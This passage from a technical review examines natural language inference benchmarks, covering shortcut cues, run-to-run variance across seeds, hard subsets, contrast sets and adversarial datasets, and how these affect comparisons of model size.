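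Results from longer training are evidence against the extension. Longer training usually helps on HANS, because exceptions take longer to learn. But when Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT-base for 20 passes instead of three, it learned the negation exceptions in the training set almost perfectly and did no better on new ones. Perhaps three passes are enough for the model to learn all it can from 27,000 exceptions, or perhaps the remaining errors come from sentences that are hard for other reasons.

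The forgotten examples offer some indirect support. In the bag-of-words network's list, negation words are slightly less common in contradictions (9.9 percent) than in other examples (11.5 percent), so the cue no longer predicts contradiction. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found the same in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which models can often judge a claim without reading the evidence. Training models again on FEVER's forgotten examples improved accuracy on a test set designed to prevent this shortcut from working. This is the closest result to a test of hypothesis-only cues, but Rajaee and colleagues' findings on overlap give reason to doubt that the counterexamples themselves caused the improvement.

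Adding examples that contradict a cue doesn't always help either. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models trained on SNLI examples plus versions that people had minimally edited to change the label. These models did worse than models trained on ordinary SNLI data when "and false is not true" was added to the hypothesis. That test is a poor measure of the negation cue, and the edited examples weren't aimed at negation. Some editors may have made hypotheses false by adding "not", which would strengthen the cue.

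The direct test would be to repeat the deletion experiment for negation. Researchers would retrain models of several sizes on MultiNLI without the entailed and neutral examples that contain negation, and, as a control, on MultiNLI without the same number of random examples. If larger models do better because of these exceptions, most of their advantage should disappear when the exceptions are removed. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

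For hypothesis-only cues as a whole, it is hard to say which examples one would delete. The neutral hypothesis "The nurse is not tired after a long night shift" goes against the negation cue but supports the cue that added detail means neutral, so deleting it would strengthen the first cue and weaken the second. The hard subset is the closest thing to a single group of exceptions, but it makes up a third of SNLI's test set and nearly half of MultiNLI's, which is too much to call rare.

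Some individual cues also have no exceptions, such as the phrase "nobody is" in SNLI's training data. If models learn to stop using a shortcut only from exceptions in their training data, fine-tuning on SNLI should not teach a model of any size that "Nobody is in the corridor" can be true. A larger model that gets such pairs right must have learned to do so from pretraining or from exceptions with similar words. No study has checked this across model sizes.

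## How much results vary between training runs

Two fine-tuning runs on the same model and data end with different parameters, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the training examples arrive in random order. The difference hardly matters on MultiNLI's ordinary test examples, but on some challenge sets it can matter as much as tripling a model's size. Comparing sizes with only one run each may be misleading there.

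### One hundred copies of BERT-base

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. The copies started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the matched development set, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of its examples on average.

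The copies differed far more on HANS, a challenge set built from templates to test reliance on word overlap. They varied most on lexical overlap pairs in which the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. The last column gives the standard deviation (s.d.), which measures how far runs typically fall from the average.

| Construction | Example (premise / hypothesis) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | S.d. |
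|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" / "The author saw the judge" | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" / "The athlete saw the judge" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
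| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy across all five constructions ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The average copy got about one in five of the swapped pairs right, while the BERT-base in the paper that introduced HANS got none of them right.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to how training works, changing the parameters in small steps until no small step reduces the training error any further. Training can stop at many such points, and the data may not favor one over another. A rule that uses word order and a rule that ignores it give the same answers on nearly all of MultiNLI, because so few of its examples have full word overlap without entailment. The random starting weights and example order then determine which rule a copy learns. McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger built-in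 biases toward some rules, or training data that cover more constructions.

### Two groups of solutions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models to see whether they really had settled in different places. They took two models with parameters θ_A and θ_B and blended them in varying proportions α:

θ_α = α · θ_A + (1 − α) · θ_B

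Blends of two models' weights should also do well on MultiNLI if both models lie in the same valley of the error surface, but they do worse than either model if a ridge of higher error separates the two. Sorting the models by the height of these ridges gave groups of 88 and 12.

The two groups had almost the same accuracy on MultiNLI, 84.4 and 83.9 percent. On HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, the group of 88 models averaged 30.1 percent (s.d. 11.0) and the group of 12 averaged 9.6 percent (s.d. 3.3). The 12 models behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. The other 88 took account of sentence structure, but that made them more prone to a different HANS shortcut, treating any complete clause in the premise as entailed.

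The grouping explains only part of the variation. From the published means and standard deviations, the difference between the groups accounts for about 29 percent of the variance among the 100 models:

between groups: 0.88 × 0.12 × (30.1 − 9.6)² ≈ 44

within groups: 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² ≈ 108

Most of the variation is therefore among models in the same valley of the loss surface. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which also did better on these pairs. They suggest that longer pretraining may remove the split.

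More fine-tuning may not move a run out of the worse group once it has settled there. Juneja and colleagues followed BERT models during training on the Quora paraphrase data. Some models near the boundary moved to the better group, but those well inside the worse group became more firmly settled in it.

### The training program

Results can differ more between training programs than between seeds. Bhargava and colleagues got 54.0 percent on HANS from BERT-base with the standard program (three runs) and 69 percent with their own (16 runs), although MultiNLI accuracy was almost identical.

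This 15-point gap is similar in size to the effect of using a larger model. Moving from BERT-base to BERT-large added 18 points with the first program and 9 with the second. Comparing the base result from one program with the large result from the other would suggest a gain of either 3 or 24 points, depending on which program supplied which result.

Bhargava and colleagues rule out differences in architecture, and both programs used the same optimiser with similar learning rates. The researchers suspect that batch size, the number of examples per training step, made their own program's results vary more, but they don't identify what raised the average.

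### How often a single run misranks two sizes

Suppose a larger model's scores have mean μ_L and standard deviation σ_L over many runs, and a smaller model's have μ_S and σ_S. If the scores follow a bell curve and we average *n* runs of each model, the chance that the smaller one comes out ahead is:

P(wrong order) = Φ( −√n · (μ_L − μ_S) / √(σ_L² + σ_S²) )

Tu and colleagues ran each model five times on HANS. BERT-base averaged 62.5 percent (s.d. 3.4) and BERT-large 71.4 (s.d. 0.6). The gap of 8.9 points is 2.58 times the combined standard deviation of 3.45. If scores are normally distributed, a single run of BERT-base would score higher than a single run of BERT-large about once in 200 tries. RoBERTa-base averaged 74.1 (s.d. 0.9) and RoBERTa-large 77.1 (s.d. 1.6). That gap is 1.63 times the combined standard deviation, so RoBERTa-base would score higher about once in 20 tries.

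Averaging two runs of each RoBERTa model lowers the risk of ranking them in the wrong order to 1 percent, and averaging three lowers it to 0.2 percent. Researchers need more runs to show that the difference isn't due to chance, because they must also estimate the standard deviations. A standard significance test would detect the difference only a little more than half the time with three runs of each model, and nearly 90 percent of the time with five.

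Standard deviations from five runs are imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so it helps to check them against other studies. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet ten times each on SNLI and MultiNLI combined. The table gives mean HANS accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the chance that comparing one run of each size would rank the two sizes in the wrong order.

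| Study | BERT-base | BERT-large | Wrong order (%) | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Wrong order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 62.5 (3.4) | 71.4 (0.6) | 0.5 | 74.1 (0.9) | 77.1 (1.6) | 5 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | 54.0 (0.8) | 72.0 (2.0) | under 0.1 | 73.1 (1.1) | 80.0 (0.6) | under 0.1 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | 69 (4) | 77.8 (2.4) | 3 | 77.7 (1.7) | 82.1 (1) | 1.4 |
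| Zhou and colleagues | 62.3 (1.5) | 72.4 (1.8) | under 0.1 | 72.5 (1.0) | 75.9 (1.0) | 0.8 |

Variation between runs therefore doesn't explain the advantage of large models over base models on HANS as a whole, even with few runs. Comparisons between model families are less reliable. RoBERTa-base scored clearly higher than BERT-large in Tu and colleagues' results, but the two scored about the same in Zhou and colleagues' runs.

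Comparing models on parts of HANS takes many more runs. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. If a larger model were truly 10 points better than a smaller one and both varied this much, a single run of each would rank the smaller model higher 28 percent of the time. Getting that risk below 1 percent would take 16 runs of each.

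### Why HANS varies more than MultiNLI

HANS has 30,000 examples, three times as many as MultiNLI's matched development set, so its scores might be expected to be steadier. Zhou and colleagues explain why they aren't. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels example *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of accuracy over *N* examples then has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) · Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

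The variation in test scores between training runs has two parts. The first comes from individual examples whose results change independently from run to run, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from examples that a model tends to get right or wrong together, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

If each run had an even chance of labelling any HANS example correctly, and results on all 30,000 examples were independent, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs. But the examples come from 30 constructions, with 1,000 examples each. If a run labelled either all or none of a construction's examples correctly, the standard deviation would be 9 points.

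For BERT-base, Zhou and colleagues measured both the actual standard deviation and what it would be without the second part:

| Test | Actual s.d. (points) | S.d. if examples were independent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| SNLI hard subset | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Negation stress test | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |

The tests at the bottom use examples built by rule, and those at the top use examples that people wrote freely. Choosing a better moment to stop training doesn't remove the variation between runs. When Zhou and colleagues used 80 percent of HANS to pick the best saved version of each run and tested on the rest, mean accuracy rose from 61.6 to 64.3 percent, but the standard deviation barely changed.

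### Variation on negation and hypothesis-only cues

Zhou and colleagues also experimented with two tests more closely related to negation and hypothesis-only cues: the negation stress test, which adds "and false is not true", and SNLI's hard subset.

| Family | Negation test, base (%) | Negation test, large (%) | Wrong order from one run of each (%) | S.d. on hard subset, base / large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
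| BERT | 55.4 (0.65) | 62.3 (1.55) | under 0.1 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| RoBERTa | 57.4 (0.63) | 60.0 (2.04) | 11 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| XLNet | 57.2 (0.56) | 60.5 (3.25) | 16 | 0.37 / 0.30 |

On the negation test, the large models vary two to six times as much between runs as the base models. Comparing a single run of each could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of size in RoBERTa and XLNet. On the hard subset, variation is small and doesn't grow with size.

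These figures are a reason for caution about some single results on the negation test. *Adversarial NLI* reported BERT five points ahead of XLNet. In Zhou and colleagues' ten-run averages, BERT-large leads XLNet-large by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so it isn't clear that BERT is better. The negation itself also seems to lower scores less. Aspillaga and colleagues' large models scored 4 to 11 points lower with the negated clause than with the control clause "and true is true". In the ten-run averages, the difference was 2 points for BERT, 3 for RoBERTa and 7 for XLNet, although the two studies used different training data.

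Larger models don't always vary less between runs. On HANS, BERT-large varied less than BERT-base in two of the four sets of results above and more in the other two. Bhargava and colleagues' smallest models hardly varied, because every run stayed near 50 percent. One possible explanation is that variation is greatest at sizes where some runs learn to avoid the shortcut and others don't, and lower for models that always fail or nearly always succeed. This would also explain why the large models vary more on the negation test, where they have begun to improve but are still far from their ordinary accuracy.

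None of these studies reports how much worst-group accuracy on misleading negation varies between training runs. Those groups consist of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so accuracy on them may vary more like accuracy on the hard subset than accuracy on HANS. All the models are encoders with fewer than 400 million parameters, so the results may not hold for fine-tuned decoders with billions.

### Pretraining is random too

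Most comparisons of model size use one published copy of each pretrained model. Repeating the fine-tuning shows how that copy behaves, but a copy pretrained the same way from a different seed might behave differently. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times and fine-tuned each copy five times.

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy agreed on 88.3 percent of HANS's non-entailed pairs, while models from different copies agreed on 81.9 percent. The drop was smaller on MultiNLI, from 93.6 to 90.1 percent. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

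If σ_P is the standard deviation due to pretraining and σ_F the one due to fine-tuning, the average of *n* fine-tuning runs from one pretrained copy has this variance:

σ_P² + σ_F² / n

More fine-tuning runs reduce only the second term. Suppose that HANS scores for each size of RoBERTa had a standard deviation of 2 points across pretraining seeds, and that the true gap between the sizes was 3 points. Comparing one pretrained copy of each size would then give the wrong order 14 percent of the time, however often researchers repeated the fine-tuning. The calculations in the previous sections test only whether the published copy of RoBERTa-large beats the published copy of RoBERTa-base.

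Sellam and colleagues propose a test that accounts for chance variation from both pretraining seeds and test examples. It repeatedly samples seeds and examples with replacement and recalculates the difference between the two models each time. If the larger model does better in nearly every sample, its advantage is unlikely to depend on particular seeds or examples. The test is hard to run because it requires several pretraining runs, and each of theirs took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips.

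### Single examples on which larger models do worse

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined whether larger models do better on every MultiNLI example or only on average. They pretrained five sizes of BERT, from BERT-mini to BERT-large, ten times each and fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 50 models per size.

Comparing one model of each size can't show whether larger models stop relying on hypothesis-only and negation cues, because results vary too much between training runs. In one such comparison, BERT-large did worse than BERT-base on 4.5 percent of all examples and better on 7 percent, but even two BERT-base models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed disagree on about 8 percent. Zhong and colleagues therefore calculated how often models of each size got each example right. BERT-large's success rate was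 at least 40 percentage points below BERT-mini's on 4.2 percent of the examples.

Some of these cases could still be due to chance. To estimate how many, the researchers made two mixed groups, each containing half of the BERT-mini models and half of the BERT-large models. Model size can't explain a difference between these groups, and gaps of 40 points appeared on only 0.35 percent of examples. Subtracting this leaves at least 3.9 percent of examples on which BERT-large is truly worse than BERT-mini, although it is about 10 points more accurate overall. BERT-large is also truly worse than BERT-base on at least 1.2 percent of examples.

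The repeated runs also separate the two sources of chance. The table gives the average variance of a model's success on a single example:

| Model | Due to pretraining | Due to fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| BERT-small | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| BERT-medium | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| BERT-base | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| BERT-large | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

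As models grow, the pretraining seed causes less variation between runs and the fine-tuning seed causes slightly more, so the total variation hardly changes. These results are for ordinary MultiNLI examples, and the balance between the two seeds could differ on a challenge set.

Wrong labels explain some of the examples on which BERT-large does worse. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, an annotator checked examples that BERT-mini nearly always got right and BERT-large nearly always got wrong, mixed with others so that the annotator couldn't tell which were which. The annotator judged the label clearly correct for 66 percent of these examples, compared with 86 percent of the others. Many of the examples BERT-large got wrong were therefore correctly labeled, and the researchers found no obvious pattern when they read through them.

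Cues could lead a small model to get some examples right that a larger model gets wrong. For example, a small model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "never" will get some difficult contradictions right without working out what the premise implies. A larger model that gives more weight to the premise may misread it and get the same examples wrong. Zhong and colleagues did not sort the examples by cue, but they released all the models' predictions, so other researchers could check this without training new ones.

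## Hard subsets, contrast sets and adversarial sets

To make cues less useful, researchers have selected hard examples from existing test sets, edited test examples by hand, and paid people to write examples that a particular model gets wrong. Larger models usually score higher on all three kinds of set, but the reason for the gain differs by kind.

### Splitting a test set into easy and hard parts

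Gururangan and colleagues put the test examples that their hypothesis-only fastText classifier got wrong in the hard subset and the rest in the easy subset. If *e* is the easy share, a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = e · (easy accuracy) + (1 − e) · (hard accuracy)

FastText labeled 67 percent of SNLI correctly without the premise, so *e* is 0.67 and the easy part counts for two-thirds of the overall score. DIIN, the best of the three full-input models that Gururangan and colleagues tested, scored 93.4 percent on the easy part and 72.7 percent on the hard part. The formula gives 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 86.6 percent, close to the published overall score of 86.5 percent.

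All three models predate BERT. The error ratio below is the error rate on the hard part divided by the error rate on the easy part.

| Model | SNLI easy / hard (%) | Error ratio | MultiNLI matched, easy / hard (%) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 / 69.4 | 4.0 | 85.3 / 55.8 | 3.0 |
| ESIM | 92.6 / 71.3 | 3.9 | 86.2 / 59.3 | 2.9 |
| DIIN | 93.4 / 72.7 | 4.1 | 87.6 / 64.1 | 2.9 |

If a larger model relied less on cues, its errors should fall at a faster rate on hard examples than on easy ones. From DAM to DIIN, errors fell by 19 percent on MultiNLI's hard part and 16 percent on its easy part, so the better model improved at nearly the same rate on both, even though accuracy rose by eight points on the hard part and only two on the easy part. The rare MultiNLI groups with misleading negation showed the same pattern across sizes of BERT.

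The ratio would stay above 1 even for a model that used no cues, partly because wrong labels are more common in the hard part. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, checked 50 SNLI training examples and disagreed with 4 percent of the labels. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 test labels are wrong and that fastText predicts a third of those wrong labels by chance. About 27 would then fall among the 330 hard examples and 13 among the 670 easy ones, so a perfect model would score 92 percent on the hard part and 98 percent on the easy part. Some easy examples may also involve simpler reasoning. For example, "animal" is a cue for entailment, but a model can also infer "animal" from "dog" just by knowing that dogs are animals.

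For pretrained models, overall scores at least limit what the hard-subset scores can be. *Adversarial NLI* reports 91.3 percent on SNLI for BERT-large and 92.6 for RoBERTa-large. Even if BERT-large got every easy example right, it would need (91.3 − 67) / 0.33 = 73.6 percent on the hard part, which is higher than DIIN's score. RoBERTa-large would need at least 77.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much newer decoder, has the same minimum because it also reached 92.6 percent when Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned it on SNLI. But if these models did equally well on both parts, their hard scores would be 91 to 93 percent. The possible ranges overlap so much that overall accuracy can't show which model has the smallest gap between easy and hard examples.

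### The subset depends on the classifier that did the sorting

Which SNLI examples count as hard depends on the hypothesis-only classifier used to sort them. FastText leaves 33 percent of SNLI in the hard subset. Proebsting and Poliak's Naive Bayes classifier would leave 36 percent, and their BERT-base classifier would leave 28 percent. A better classifier detects subtler cues, which moves more examples into the easy subset.

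Removing the easy examples doesn't remove cues either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all contradictions containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, where it becomes a new cue for those labels. A model that learned the opposite of the usual shortcut would do well on such a subset.

When a stronger model sorts the examples, a larger share of those it gets wrong are also mislabeled. Stacey and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a decoder from OpenAI, to label SNLI training examples, then checked 50 where its label differed from the dataset's. They disagreed with the dataset's label in 54 percent of them. This is about what we would expect from the earlier figures. If 4 percent of labels are wrong and the model misses 7.5 percent of examples, wrong labels could account for just over half of the misses. Both estimates of wrong labels come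 from small samples that one author judged, and some of the disagreements may be matters of opinion.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect of the sorter with 18 encoders and similar models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, AFLite, lets the sorter see both sentences. It works as follows:

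1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a tenth of the training data and record its internal summary of every example.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of those summaries.
3. Remove the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly, then repeat with what remains.

Most of the 18 models scored between 80 and 90 percent on MultiNLI's full development set, but none scored above 45 percent on the subset left after sorting with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa. With strong sorters, the models' scores on SNLI and MultiNLI clustered between about 35 and 45 percent, and their ranking changed from one sorter to the next. Nearly every model also dropped several places in the ranking on a subset sorted by its own pretrained version.

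The stronger the model Phang and colleagues used to filter SNLI and MultiNLI, the less human annotators agreed about the labels of the remaining examples. The number of remaining examples did not fall steadily. The researchers can't say how many of these examples are ambiguous, mislabelled or just difficult.

The weakest models, including BERT-base, did slightly better on MultiNLI and SNLI as the sorter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak sorters leave in examples that go against simple shortcuts, which weak models get wrong. A strong sorter labels those examples correctly and removes them. If they are right, a subset sorted by a weak model is the better test of whether larger models stop relying on simple cues, even though it looks less demanding.

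Hard subsets can also be built from the cues themselves, without training a model to sort the examples. *HypoNLI* (2020) collected word patterns that correlate with a label and called an example hard only if all the patterns in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. In one hard example, both "no" and "his way" are misleading. Readers can see why each example is classed as hard, but the size of the subsets still depends on the threshold for counting a pattern. With the published threshold, the easy and hard subsets together contain 2,087 SNLI test examples, about a fifth of the test set.

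### Contrast sets and the consistency score

Contrast sets add new examples instead of sorting existing ones. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts, preferably the dataset's creators, edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the correct label. The experts should edit without consulting a model, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. Because the edits are small, most cues remain in the edited examples.

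In one of their datasets, the task is to say whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that uniforms emphasise social divisions opposes the claim that pupils should wear them. If an editor changes the claim to say that uniforms should be banned, the same statement supports it. A model that uses only the statement will get one of the two versions wrong.

The consistency score gives credit only when a model gets every version right. With *J* contrast sets, where S_j contains an original example and its edited versions:

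consistency = (100 / J) · Σ_j Π_{(x, y) ∈ S_j} 1( f(x) = y )

The product is 1 if the model's answer f(x) matches the correct label y for every version, and 0 otherwise. For example, the hypothesis "Nobody is in the corridor" contradicts the premise "A nurse is pouring coffee in the corridor" but follows from the premise "The corridor is empty". A model that answers "contradiction" both times has an accuracy of 50 percent and a consistency of zero.

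On the dataset of claims and statements, RoBERTa scored 90.3 percent on the original examples and 85.7 percent on the edited ones, with a consistency of 78.8. People scored 91.5 percent on a sample of the originals and 90.3 percent on the edited versions, so the edits made the task only slightly harder for them. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, not including SNLI or MultiNLI, and tested only one model on each.

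The closest comparison across sizes is of the UnifiedQA models on CondaQA, where both accuracy and consistency rose with model size. Higher accuracy raises consistency by itself. If a model's answers to a question on its four passages (one original and three edited) were independent, its consistency would be its accuracy to the fourth power.

| UnifiedQA parameters | Accuracy (%) | Consistency if answers were independent (%) | Actual consistency (%) |
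|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.0 | 11 | 17.5 |
| 770 million | 66.7 | 20 | 30.2 |
| 3 billion | 73.3 | 29 | 42.2 |

Actual consistency is about one and a half times the calculated figure at every model size. The rise in consistency is therefore roughly what would be expected from the gain in accuracy, and it gives no sign that larger models have become especially good at following the edits. Consistency scores also aren't comparable between datasets with different numbers of versions per set, because each extra version makes a model less likely to get the whole set right.

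Gardner and colleagues note that a low score on a contrast set can reveal that a model uses a mistaken decision rule, but a high score can't confirm that its rule is correct, because editors can write only a few of the possible variations.

### Revised SNLI pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit SNLI pairs to produce something close to a contrast set. For each original pair, workers kept the hypothesis and revised the premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. They also revised the hypothesis twice and kept the premise. Other workers checked the labels. The test set has 400 original pairs, 800 with revised premises and 800 with revised hypotheses.

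| Model trained on all of SNLI | Original pairs (%) | Revised premises (%) | Revised hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only recurrent network | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| BERT-base, full input | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The hypothesis-only result on revised premises follows from the dataset's design. Each hypothesis appears with all three labels, and the network always predicts the same label for it, so exactly one of the three predictions is correct. When the prediction for the original is correct (69 percent of the time), both predictions for the revisions are wrong. Otherwise, one of the two is correct. Accuracy on the revisions should therefore be (100 − 69) / 2 = 15.5 percent, almost exactly what Kaushik and colleagues found.

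BERT-base scores 54.3 percent, far above that, so it does use the premise, but it scores 36 points lower than on the original pairs. The revised hypotheses are a weaker test because they introduce cues of their own. "No" is among the words that editors most often added when they turned an entailment into a contradiction, and the hypothesis-only network still gets 53.2 percent of these pairs right.

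Kaushik and colleagues don't report a consistency score, and it can't be calculated from the accuracies they publish. BERT-base's accuracy of 54.3 percent on the revised premises could mean that it got both right for 54.3 percent of the hypotheses and both wrong for the rest, or that it got exactly one right for most hypotheses. Its consistency over the original and the two revised premises could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 54 percent.

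After training on only 8,300 pairs, most of them revised, BERT-base scored 64.6 percent on revised premises, ten points higher than after training on 500,000 ordinary pairs. However, the training and test revisions reflect the same editors' habits, and other researchers later found that training on these pairs didn't help on other datasets.

Kaushik and colleagues tested only one size of BERT. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better on pairs with revised premises, but neither had been fine-tuned on SNLI for the test. They therefore differ from BERT in how much they had learned from SNLI's cues, as well as in size.

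### Examples written to fool a particular model

For the Adversarial NLI dataset (ANLI), workers wrote hypotheses in rounds, each round targeting a particular model. The test sets contain only examples that the round's model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed.

The target in the first round was BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds, it was a group of RoBERTa-large models with different seeds, also trained on a fact-checking dataset and data from the earlier rounds. The table shows BERT-large and RoBERTa-large trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI.

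| Test set | Target | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | none | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| MultiNLI matched | none | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| ANLI round 1 | BERT-large | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa-large | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa-large | 28.8 | 22.1 |

BERT-large scores zero in round 1 because the test set consists of its own errors. RoBERTa-large outperforms BERT-large on the ordinary test sets but scores lower in the two rounds that targeted it. Its scores in both rounds are below the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Phang and colleagues found the same disadvantage when they fine-tuned their own models. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large was markedly below chance.

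A test built from one model's errors also lowers the scores of similar models. Suppose models A and B each get 10 percent of all possible examples wrong, and workers build a test from A's errors. A scores zero on it. B scores 90 percent if its errors are unrelated to A's, but only 40 percent if it shares 60 percent of A's errors because the two had similar pretraining. A and B are equally accurate on the full set of examples in both cases. A comparison of model sizes is therefore unfair if the test was built against one of the models being compared, or a close relative of one.

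Workers' success rates are not affected by this selection. In round 1, 18.3 percent of the hypotheses they wrote fooled BERT-large and passed the human check. In round 2, 8.1 percent did the same with the RoBERTa models, and workers needed an average of 6.4 attempts, up from 3.4. RoBERTa was harder to fool, although its extra training data may explain part of the difference.

### Larger decoders on the same benchmarks

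*Lost in Inference* tested six decoder models on five NLI benchmarks: SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, which asks for the more plausible explanation of a pair of events. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, and the other three were Mistral models. All six were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model was given a few solved examples before choosing an answer.

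Accuracy rose with model size on every benchmark, except that on αNLI it levelled off at around 85 percent at 70 billion parameters. Without solved examples, all the models did poorly on everything but αNLI. ANLI was the hardest benchmark, and no model got above 70 percent on it. The workers who wrote ANLI weren't trying to fool any of these decoders, so the comparison between Llama sizes doesn't have the problem that affects RoBERTa. The comparison still doesn't show which cues, if any, the smaller models were following.

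The study also looked for the effect of disputed labels. It found some ambiguity in each of 40 MultiNLI mistakes by the largest Llama. In one example, the premise includes "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexation is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people.

Those 100 judgements come from ChaosNLI, a collection of new labels for about 1,500 examples from each of SNLI and MultiNLI. These examples are harder than average. *Lost in Inference* scored the models against both the original labels and the new majority labels.

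| Llama 3.1 | MultiNLI, original labels (%) | MultiNLI, majority of 100 (%) | SNLI, original labels (%) | SNLI, majority of 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| 70 billion | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| 405 billion | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |

On the MultiNLI examples, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 8 points with the original labels and nearly 17 with the new ones. The next step up in size adds 6 points with the original labels but only 2 with the new ones. When people disagree this much about the labels, the measured benefit of size can depend as much on which labels are used as on the models.

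Stacey and colleagues compared fine-tuned encoders with three commercial decoders: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R. The sizes of the first two are undisclosed. They trained the encoders on all 550,000 SNLI examples and the decoders on 10,000.

| Model | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI matched (%) | WANLI (%) | ANLI round 1 (%) | ANLI round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 85.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 28.3 |
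| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 87.8 | 61.6 | 53.2 | 37.1 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 87.0 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 | 72.7 | 61.5 |

They conclude that the decoders are much more robust and that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for this kind of research. The decoders are much more robust on ANLI, but DeBERTa-large matches them on MultiNLI and WANLI. ANLI may exaggerate the difference because workers wrote its examples to fool encoders. Its premises are also longer than SNLI's, which may favour models with more pretraining, and the decoders may have seen parts of it before.

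Fine-tuning on SNLI raised the decoders' accuracy on SNLI but lowered it on harder data. Gemini's SNLI accuracy rose from 82.4 to 92.6 percent, while its average over six difficult test sets, including ANLI and WANLI, fell from 76.9 to 65.9. GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 64.8 to 59.6. Either learning SNLI's cues or adapting to its short photo captions could cause such a drop. In both cases, a large pretrained model loses some of its advantage when it is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset.

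### Old failures and newer models

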